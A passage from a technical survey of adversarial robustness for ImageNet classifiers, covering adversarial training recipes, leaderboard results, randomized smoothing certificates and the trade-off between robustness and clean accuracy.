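Models trained on single-step attacks can remain vulnerable to PGD. A single-step attack computes one gradient and takes one step of the maximum allowed size in that direction, so training tests only points near the edge of the perturbation ball. The training loss can therefore fall even if the loss is still high halfway to the edge, or if the gradient at the starting point becomes a poor guide to the rest of the ball. PGD takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient at each, so it still finds the errors.

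Shafahi and colleagues describe an early case in which an ImageNet network resisted the targeted single-step attack it had trained on but failed completely against the multi-step version. Starting the attack from a random point makes this failure less likely, while larger perturbation budgets make it more likely. The practical safeguard is to run PGD on a few batches after every epoch and return to earlier weights if accuracy against it drops.

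Xie and colleagues' robust accuracy of 33.0% shows that single-step adversarial training can run for 100 epochs on ImageNet without collapsing. However, their ResNet-50 scored 48.7% against the single-step attack used in training, so accuracy against that attack overstated its robustness by almost 16 points.

### Smooth activation functions

The ReLU's gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero. Xie and colleagues suspected that these jumps harm adversarial training twice over, since it uses gradients both to attack the images and to update the weights. They tested this with parametric softplus,

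f(x) = (1/α) log(1 + exp(αx)),

which at α = 10 closely follows the ReLU but rounds off the corner. At first they used its gradient in place of the ReLU's in the backward pass only, so the network's outputs were still those of a ReLU network. Then they replaced the ReLU altogether. The last row of the table uses SiLU, another smooth function, x multiplied by 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

| Where the smooth function replaces ReLU (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy | PGD, 200 steps, l-infinity 4/255 |
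|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both sets of gradients | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| Whole network, parametric softplus | about 69% | 38.7% |
| Whole network, SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Improving the gradients used to update the weights helped more than improving those used for the attack. Adding a second attack step when training the ReLU network gained only 0.6 points.

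The smooth networks' gain under PGD is unlikely to come from masked gradients, because smoothing should make gradient-based attacks more effective. When Xie and colleagues used a smooth gradient in a single-step attack on a standard ReLU network, the network's accuracy fell from 16.9% to 12.9%. PGD is therefore, if anything, a harder test for the smooth networks than for the ReLU baseline.

Smoothness doesn't explain the whole gain. Parametric softplus and SiLU are both smooth but differ by 3.6 points, and SiLU can also output negative values. To separate the two effects, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs. Networks using it were still clearly more robust than those using ReLU.

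### Starting weights, augmentation and longer training

ConvNeXt and vision transformers (ViTs) normally use a smooth activation function. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) measured which other changes help. They trained every network with two attack steps and an l-infinity budget of 4/255. One change was to the stem, the first part of the network that processes the image. The usual stem divides the image into patches, 16 by 16 pixels for a ViT and 4 by 4 for a ConvNeXt, and converts each patch separately in one operation. A convolutional stem produces an output of the same size through several small overlapping convolutions.

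The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation radius of 4/255 for l-infinity and 2 for l2. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Training recipe | ConvNeXt-T: l-infinity | l2 | ConvNeXt-T, conv. stem: l-infinity | l2 | ViT-S, conv. stem: l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.4% | 39.2% |
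| Starting weights from standard training | 41.6% | 42.4% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 44.3% | 47.1% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 38.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 47.1% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 38.0% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 48.1% | 50.4% |

Although a standard network has almost no robustness, its weights are a much better starting point for adversarial training than random ones. They already give a low loss on clean images, which seems to get adversarial training through its difficult early stages. Starting from weights trained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset gave no further benefit.

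Good starting weights also made heavy augmentation possible. Augmentation alters the training images at random, for instance by distorting them, erasing parts or blending two photographs. Earlier teams had found that heavy augmentation made adversarial training collapse, and training also failed when Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights.

Longer training helped all the networks in the table, but it had hurt Xie and colleagues' ReLU ResNet-50. Doubling that network's training to 200 epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8. Training loss also fell, so the drop in robust accuracy looks like overfitting to the training images. Heavy augmentation makes those images harder to memorise, which may be why Singh and colleagues could train for six times as long and still gain, though the two experiments differ in too many other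 ways to be sure.

The number of attack steps mattered much less. Going from one step to two raised the l-infinity accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem from 46.4% to 47.5% in a 50-epoch run, and going from two to three added 0.7 points in a 300-epoch run.

Singh and colleagues list two adversarially trained ResNet-50s from earlier work at 33.2% and 35.5%. ConvNeXt-T starts only a few points higher, at 37.1%, and gains another 11.5 points from the training recipe. So most of its apparent advantage over the ResNet-50s comes from training, though the comparison includes no ResNet-50 trained with the full recipe. Size also helps. ConvNeXt-B, which has about three times as many weights as ConvNeXt-T, reached 56.1% with a convolutional stem.

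Testing at a higher resolution can raise robust accuracy without further training. Singh and colleagues tested that ConvNeXt-B on images of 256 pixels a side instead of the 224 it had trained on, and its robust accuracy rose to 57.3%. The larger images let the attacker change more values by the same 4/255, but the network's better accuracy at the higher resolution evidently outweighed the stronger attack. At a budget of 8/255 the benefit was smaller, and by 320 pixels it had become a loss.

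### Web-scale data

Adversarial training on captioned web images produces a great deal of robustness, whereas the original CLIP, trained on such images without it, had none at 4/255. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained AdvXL, a family of vision transformers, on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, which contains about a billion captioned images from the web.

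Training started with small images to reduce compute. The largest model, ViT-g/14, processed 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels a side, then 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336. An 84-pixel image has 36 patches, while a 224-pixel one has 256. Even so, the first stage processed as many images as about 4,000 epochs of ImageNet and accounts for more than nine-tenths of all the patches processed.

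Wang and colleagues report 83.9% clean accuracy for the ViT-g/14. Under AutoAttack, they report 71.0% in the l-infinity norm, 70.4% in l2 and 46.7% in l1, which they say are gains of 11.4, 14.2 and 12.9 points over earlier records. That would put the earlier l2 record at 56.2%, almost exactly what Singh and colleagues' best network scored at a budget of 2, so the budgets are probably the usual 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 75 for l1.

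The following year, *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to CLIP's own training. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, so the attack perturbs each image to match the wrong caption. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, had 74.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 60.0% under attack at an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

Earlier teams had briefly fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP on adversarial ImageNet images. The best of those models reached 42.5% in the same test. The difference was larger on images other than ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in paintings, toys and other renditions, ΔCLIP scored 81.5% and the best earlier model 41.9%. ΔCLIP is also a larger network that takes larger images, so the training data doesn't explain all of the difference.

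Generated images are another source of training data. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Their abstract does not state the norm or perturbation budget. If they used the customary l-infinity budget of 4/255, the result is level with AdvXL's. They also had to correct oscillations in the training loss that led to overfitting.

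### The leaderboard

RobustBench's ImageNet track uses an l-infinity budget of 4/255, so its rankings don't measure l2 robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 30 robust models on the track, with a mean robust accuracy of 46.7%. The top model is a Swin-L transformer with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the features of an already trained network.

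The leaderboard is behind published research. Its newest model dates from 2024, and its top score is about nine points below the one Wang and colleagues report for AdvXL. All but one of its 30 ImageNet models were trained without extra data, so it mainly compares how well models do when trained on ImageNet alone.

A more recent check supports the figures near the top. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, re-tested four robust networks with AutoAttack on 1,000 validation images at 4/255. Accuracy was 62.3% for Swin-L, 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.7% for ViT-B/16 and 42.2% for ResNet-101. With 1,000 images, such figures can shift by a point or two by chance, so the unmodified Swin-L's tiny lead over the MeanSparse version is not evidence that it is more robust.

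### Attacks outside the training budget

Training at an l-infinity budget of 4/255 covers a whole l2 ball only if the ball's radius is at most 4/255, or 0.016, because an l2 attacker can put the whole change into one value. At an l2 budget of 2, the attacker can change 100 values by 51 grey levels each, while training allowed changes of at most 4 levels. An l1 budget of 75 allows still more concentrated changes, such as raising 75 values from black to full brightness.

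Any robustness at these budgets is therefore a by-product. Singh and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure this robustness in their own networks and in several from other teams, all trained at 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, ε = 2 | l1, ε = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, three attack steps | 65.9% | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, one attack step | 67.4% | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
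| ViT-S, one attack step | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Swin-B | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

MadryLab's ResNet-50, trained adversarially at an l2 budget of 3, keeps 43.0% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2, more than twice the accuracy of the ResNet-50 that wasn't trained directly for l2 robustness. PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, but at a budget of 3, AutoAttack's targeted loss lowered the MadryLab network's accuracy by only about three points more than PGD did, so the choice of attack doesn't explain the gap. These results favor training directly for l2 robustness when a ResNet-50 needs it.

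Robustness carries over to l2 perturbations much better in transformers. The models in the second and third rows come from the same team and differ by one point in l-infinity accuracy, yet the transformer's l2 accuracy is 23 points higher. A convolutional stem also helped on a ConvNeXt-T trained from random weights, adding half a point of l-infinity accuracy and 11 points of l2 accuracy, though Singh and colleagues don't know why.

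Heavy augmentation raised the l-infinity accuracy of the ConvNeXt-T with the ordinary stem by 4.9 points but lowered its l2 accuracy by 4.3. Changes that reduce robustness in one norm can therefore raise a model's rank on a leaderboard that uses another. Training on several norms at once protects against more types of perturbation, but the network then does worse in each norm than one trained for that norm alone.

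Robustness to changes with no norm limit is even harder to predict, as the ImageNet-C results showed. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust networks confidently labelled differently, such as "lion" and "race car", and then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with an individual person's choice about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants agreed with it about 86% of the time.

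The average had to be one half, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any answer. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, which were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people on 67.3% of choices, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%.

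## Guaranteed l2 robustness from Gaussian noise

When an attack fails on an adversarially trained network, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a given image by proving that no perturbation smaller than some size, the certified radius, changes the predicted label. Such proofs are hard to get for large networks. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Bounds from layer norms, like the one for AlexNet, are far too loose.

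Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a new classifier built around the network. The smoothed classifier g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network f on each, and returns the commonest label:

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + noise) = c is most probable.

The noise changes every colour value independently, with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.5, a typical change is 128 grey levels. The noise on a ResNet-50 input then has an l2 norm of about 194, which is large enough to mask an adversarial perturbation of norm 0.5 or 1.

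### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability of the commonest label under noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives x + δ the same label as x whenever ‖δ‖ is less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that f labels 90% of the noisy copies "retriever" and 10% "spaniel". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. With 99% and 1%, R would be 1.16. An earlier guarantee, which Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues derived from the theory of data privacy, gives a radius of only about 0.2 for the 90% case.

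The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. The network labels 90% of the first cloud "retriever", but the "spaniel" images could be anywhere in it. They do the most harm where the shift increases the density most. For Gaussian noise, the density at a point z changes by a factor of

exp( (2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ² ),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst possible network therefore labels everything beyond a flat border "spaniel", with the border at right angles to δ. For that network, the share of "retriever" labels after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a perturbation of 0.3 lowers this share from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the vote is tied.

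Ford and colleagues used the same flat border as an approximate model of a real network's errors. Here that border is the worst case, so the theorem needs no assumption about f. The guarantee applies only to g, so f on its own may still mislabel the photograph after a tiny perturbation.

Gaussian noise suits the l2 norm because it spreads equally in all directions, so the worst-case loss of votes depends only on the length of δ. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone, because for any δ longer than R, some network has the same two probabilities at x but a different smoothed label at x + δ.

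Real networks usually do better than this worst case. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a form of PGD and found errors within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%.

### Estimating the probabilities

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the commonest label as a guess at the winner.
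2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, assume that a single rival gets all the remaining probability and report the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a false certificate because of an unlucky sample. Correcting for this over the 500 ImageNet images in the test lowers the certified accuracy by only about one percentage point. The choice of 500 images matters more, because an accuracy near 50% then has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

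The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 that is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the cap only to about 4.3σ.

Classifying an image takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common with a perturbation slightly smaller than R, which may leave the top two classes too close for a small sample to separate.

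### What the noise level does

A network trained only on clean photographs does badly on such noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with noise at the same σ they used for certification. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table also includes a later system that removes the noise before classifying, from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). The radius 0 column shows clean accuracy.

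| ImageNet classifier | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with noise | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 trained with noise | 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 trained with noise | 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
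| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the limit that the number of samples places on the certified radius. At σ = 0.25, 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 0.95, however robust the classifier is. More noise raises this limit but obscures more of the image, which lowers clean accuracy and certified accuracy at small radii.

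Choosing σ separately for each image complicates the guarantee, because the theorem assumes the same σ at x and x + δ, and a perturbation could change the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is one attempt to vary the noise level.

Larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels halves the noise's standard deviation, so an image with sides twice as long can take twice the σ and still average down to an equally noisy small image. Its certified radius is then twice as large. Image size therefore affects R through the σ that a network can handle, even though the formula for R does not contain the number of dimensions.

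### Adversarial training and diffusion denoisers

The theorem covers any network, so later work has mostly looked for networks that classify noisy images more consistently. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained networks on images adversarially perturbed to change the vote. Their attack averages the network's probability for the correct class over several noisy copies, takes −log of that average as the loss, and follows its gradient. An earlier attack averaged the losses of the separate copies, but a few badly misclassified copies can raise that average a lot while changing few votes.

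The next step was to add noise to the adversarial images and train on them with the correct labels. With the same ResNet-50 architecture, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy because it does not train the network on the noisy images used in the vote.

Without training any models themselves, Carlini and colleagues combined a publicly available diffusion model (an image generator that learns to recover pictures from Gaussian noise) with BEiT, a transformer with 88.6% clean accuracy. For each noisy copy, they found the point in the diffusion model's schedule where the noise level matches σ, removed the noise in a single pass, and classified the result. This method reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 33% for an earlier system that used specially trained denoisers.

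Part of the gain comes from the larger models and extra training data. The denoiser and classifier together have about 857 million parameters, compared with about 25 million in a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the same method reached 63.0% certified accuracy with a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and 55.7% with a wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10.

Image generators normally remove noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that this made the images harder to classify. Each step adds fresh noise, and the model adds sharp details that weren't in the photograph. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra steps add variance. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids this and did better than a single pass on CIFAR-10.

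At radius 3, the diffusion system certified only 13.1% of images, compared with 20% for adversarially trained smoothing. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the denoiser turns very noisy pictures into other objects. Their smaller sample of 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image probably contributes too. At σ = 1 and the usual 0.1% failure probability, an image can be certified at radius 3 with that sample only if the classifier mislabels no more than about three copies. With 100,000 copies, it can mislabel about 100, which is about three times the error rate.

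The strongest recent ImageNet results come from Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They train a single network, with no separate denoiser, to give a clean photograph and its noisier versions the same internal representation, then fine-tune it with labels. They report certified accuracy 5.3% higher than Carlini and colleagues' on average across radii, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii.

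Other recent gains are harder to compare. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST digits from 89.8% to 92.0% at radius 1.25. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for an earlier method. The new method calculates the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network. Unless it also bounds the error of that approximation, its certificates are weaker than Cohen and colleagues', which don't assume the network is locally linear.

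### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The next table shows the best certified accuracy at each radius alongside the PGD results for MadryLab's two ResNet-50s. DRT is a method for training ensembles, which are groups of networks that classify together. The SmoothAdv row shows Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained smoothing, and most of its figures come from Carlini and colleagues' comparison.

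| ImageNet classifier | Kind of figure | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with noise | Certified | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv ResNet-50 | Certified | 56% | 43% | 27% | 20% |
| DRT ensemble | Certified | 46.8% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser and BEiT | Certified | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Under PGD | 2.98% | 0.37% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
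| ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ε = 3 | Under PGD | 54.42% | 50.67% | 43.02% | 35.09% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack, apart from the small chance of false certificates, while accuracy under PGD is an upper bound. Comparing one classifier's certified accuracy with another's PGD accuracy can therefore rank them only when the certified figure is higher. At an l2 radius of 0.5, the diffusion system's certified 71.1% is well above the adversarially trained ResNet-50's 54.42% under PGD, so no future attack should reverse that order. This doesn't show that smoothing is the better method, because the diffusion system is much larger and the ResNet-50 was trained for a budget of 3.

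At a budget of 3, the adversarially trained network scores higher than the smoothed classifiers, but it may not be more robust. AutoAttack's targeted loss has already lowered the network's accuracy to about 28%, and a better attack might lower it further. The smoothed classifiers may also withstand many perturbations for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

Salman and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of their models was higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' models under attack. A weak attack would have hidden this difference. With only one noisy copy per gradient, Salman and colleagues' attack did worse than ordinary PGD on the base network, and it kept improving up to about 128 copies.

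### The cost of a certificate

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds with a ResNet-50 on one graphics card, while a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. Diffusion models can add much more time. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes per image with 10,000 noisy copies for DensePure, which denoises in several steps and takes a majority vote. Their own network needs no denoiser and reduced the computation for inference by a factor of 85 on average relative to diffusion-based methods.

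*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because it requires too much computation and leaves some chance of a false certificate. It instead scales up networks that have a known limit on how much a change in the input can change the output. Their certificates are deterministic and don't require noisy copies of the input. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues described smoothing as the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet, but networks with a known limit now have up to billions of parameters.

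### Why the method fits l-infinity badly

An l2 certificate also gives an l-infinity one, because changing each of an image's d values by at most a changes the image by at most a√d in l2 norm. On a 224 by 224 image, an l2 radius of 1.5 therefore covers changes of up to about 1/255 in every value. Salman and colleagues certified 38.2% of ImageNet images at that l-infinity radius, with 54.6% clean accuracy.

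A guarantee covering the usual l-infinity budget of 4/255 would need an l2 radius of 6.1. Even if 99.9% of noisy copies got the same label, σ would have to be about 2, twice the range from black to white.

Other noise distributions can't remove this difficulty. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that certifies a fixed l-infinity radius for every possible base network must have a typical size per pixel that grows as √d, so in a large enough image the noise drowns out the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) concludes that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d for norms like l-infinity.

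*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar limit for methods that use only the probability of a correct label under noise. According to the paper, a certificate could get past this limit by using more information about the base network.

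## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than standard networks of the same design. The cleanest measurement for l2 training comes from a transfer learning study by Salman and colleagues, who trained four residual networks at several l2 budgets and kept the rest of the recipe the same. Two of the networks are versions of ResNet-50, one with layers twice as wide and the other with layers four times as wide. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet.

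| Training budget ε (l2) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Double-width ResNet-50 | Quadruple-width ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 69.79% | 75.80% | 76.97% | 77.91% |
| 0.05 | 69.15% | 75.59% | 77.17% | 77.77% |
| 0.1 | 68.77% | 74.78% | 76.74% | 77.64% |
| 0.25 | 67.43% | 74.14% | 76.21% | 77.10% |
| 0.5 | 65.49% | 73.16% | 75.11% | 76.52% |
| 1 | 62.32% | 70.43% | 73.41% | 75.51% |
| 3 | 53.12% | 62.83% | 66.90% | 69.67% |
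| 5 | 45.59% | 56.13% | 60.94% | 65.20% |

Training ResNet-50 at budgets up to 0.05 lowers its clean accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, which is within the sampling error of a test on 50,000 images. A budget of 0.5 lowers it by 2.6 points. A budget of 3 lowers it by 13.0 points, so the network mislabels 37% of clean photographs instead of 24%.

Wider networks lose less clean accuracy. At a budget of 3, ResNet-50 lost 13.0 points, its double-width version 10.1 and its quadruple-width version 8.2. The smaller ResNet-18 lost 16.7. Salman and colleagues also trained six other designs at that budget. DenseNet-161, the most accurate of them, lost 11.3 points, while the small ShuffleNet lost 21.4.

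The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the training recipe. MadryLab's ResNet-50, trained at the same l2 budget of 3, has 57.90% clean accuracy, almost five points lower than Salman and colleagues' network. Their network's higher accuracy may come from better training or from weaker robustness, because training against a weaker attack also preserves clean accuracy.

Training against l-infinity perturbations also lowers clean accuracy. At a budget of 4/255, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 17.3 points, their ResNet-50 lost 11.9 and their double-width network lost 8.6, all close to the losses at an l2 budget of 3.

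### How far robust models trail standard ones

Papers on robust models often leave out the accuracy of a standard model. Bunzel built *VanillaBench* to supply it for every model on RobustBench. The 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, tested at an l-infinity budget of 4/255, have an average clean accuracy of 73.1%. That is 8.5 points below standard networks of the same architecture and 17.9 points below the best standard model, which scores 91.0%. Individual robust models range from 20.5 points below the standard network of the same architecture to 0.4 points above it.

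The 17.9-point gap overstates how much clean accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best standard model, CoCa, is a large network trained on captioned web images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no data beyond ImageNet. Bunzel also lists a best score for standard models trained without extra data, but that score is the same 91.0%, so the filter evidently failed to remove CoCa.

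The 8.5-point gap is a better estimate, though probably too low for the older designs. This is because Bunzel took the standard accuracies from the original training recipes in a public model library, even where the library offers weights from an improved recipe. Some captions in the paper also don't match its tables. They list the standard reference as 93.58%, higher than any standard accuracy in the tables, and the matched gaps as 8.5 to 20 points, although 8.5 is the average.

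Average clean accuracy on the ImageNet track rose from 60.3% for models published in 2020 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. A better architecture or recipe can raise both clean and robust accuracy. On the 1,000 images that Reznik and colleagues used, a double-width ResNet-50 from 2020 had 70.5% clean accuracy and 40.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while a Swin-B transformer from 2024 had 79.1% and 53.1%. The trade-off appears when the architecture and recipe stay fixed and the training budget grows.

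### A dataset on which the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a dataset on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones:

- The reliable feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1, independently of the others.

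Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The reliable feature predicts the label 95% of the time, and a single weak feature only about 51%. But the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attack hardly affects x₁, which has to move by more than 1 to change sign. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

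δ · p / (1 − p)

against this attacker. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which x₁ and the weak features point to different classes. On clean data this happens in the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong. Under attack the weak features look like those of the wrong class, so the conflict arises in the 95% of cases where x₁ is right. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart. If it follows x₁ in a share q of conflicts, it adds 0.05q to its clean error and gains 0.95q in robust accuracy, which is 19 times as much. (Going against x₁ and the weak features when they agree costs more than it gains.)

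More data can't remove this limit, because the theorem covers every possible classifier. For a type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues also prove that standard training produces a model that relies on the weak features and has robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training produces one that ignores them and has accuracy p with or without the attack.

The theorem is about the l-infinity norm, and the example behaves differently in l2. Shifting all d weak features by 2η requires a perturbation with an l2 norm of 2η√d, which is 6 here for any d. Changing the sign of x₁ requires a norm just over 1. With an l2 budget of 1, the attacker lowers the averaging classifier's accuracy only to 97.7%, still above the 95% that x₁ provides. So with these numbers there is no trade-off in l2, because averaging the weak features is both more accurate and more robust.

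A trade-off returns in l2 if the reliable feature takes values of ±10 instead of ±1, since a budget of 6 can then reverse the weak features but not the reliable one. The two-Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues works similarly, because its fragile direction separates the classes by a very small distance. So a feature is fragile in l2 only if its total size is small, however weakly it correlates with the label.

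The theorem proves that robustness can unavoidably reduce clean accuracy, but whether it does on ImageNet depends on the photographs. The example assumes that the robust evidence is wrong 5% of the time and that no other robust evidence can correct it. A photograph of a dog has many large features that could correct it, such as the ears, legs and outline. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

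### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image data. They measured the l-infinity distance from each training image in Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes, to the nearest image with a different label. After they set aside three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images, the smallest distance was 0.180 (46 grey levels), compared with the attack budget they used of 0.005 (1.3 grey levels).

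They then prove that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier gives an image the class of the nearest possible image. A perturbation smaller than r leaves the image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same. Tsipras and colleagues' dataset doesn't meet this condition, because bell curves extend indefinitely and x₁ is sometimes wrong.

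Yang and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from a sample of images to all possible images. If a million points were drawn from Tsipras and colleagues' dataset with 10,000 weak features, a rough calculation suggests that even the closest pair with different labels would differ by about 4 in some feature. That is more than 60 times the perturbation limit of 0.06 at which the theorem applies, so the sample would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test, yet the trade-off would still hold. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they expect high accuracy on the test sets because the test images are also far from training images of other classes. New test points in the example would be just as far from training points with the other label, despite the trade-off.

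The measurements also use only nine broad classes, so they leave out much of what makes ImageNet hard, such as separating 120 breeds of dog. Finer classes seem to increase the loss of clean accuracy. On RobustBench, robust models at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 trail standard networks of the same architecture by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. For l2, an l-infinity distance of 0.180 guarantees a safe radius of only 0.09, but the true l2 distances are surely much larger, because different photographs differ in many pixels at once.

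The separation result weakens one simple explanation, that the attacker can turn a photograph of one class into an existing photograph of another. It doesn't show that a network could learn the perfect classifier from 1.28 million images.

### Too little data or too small a network

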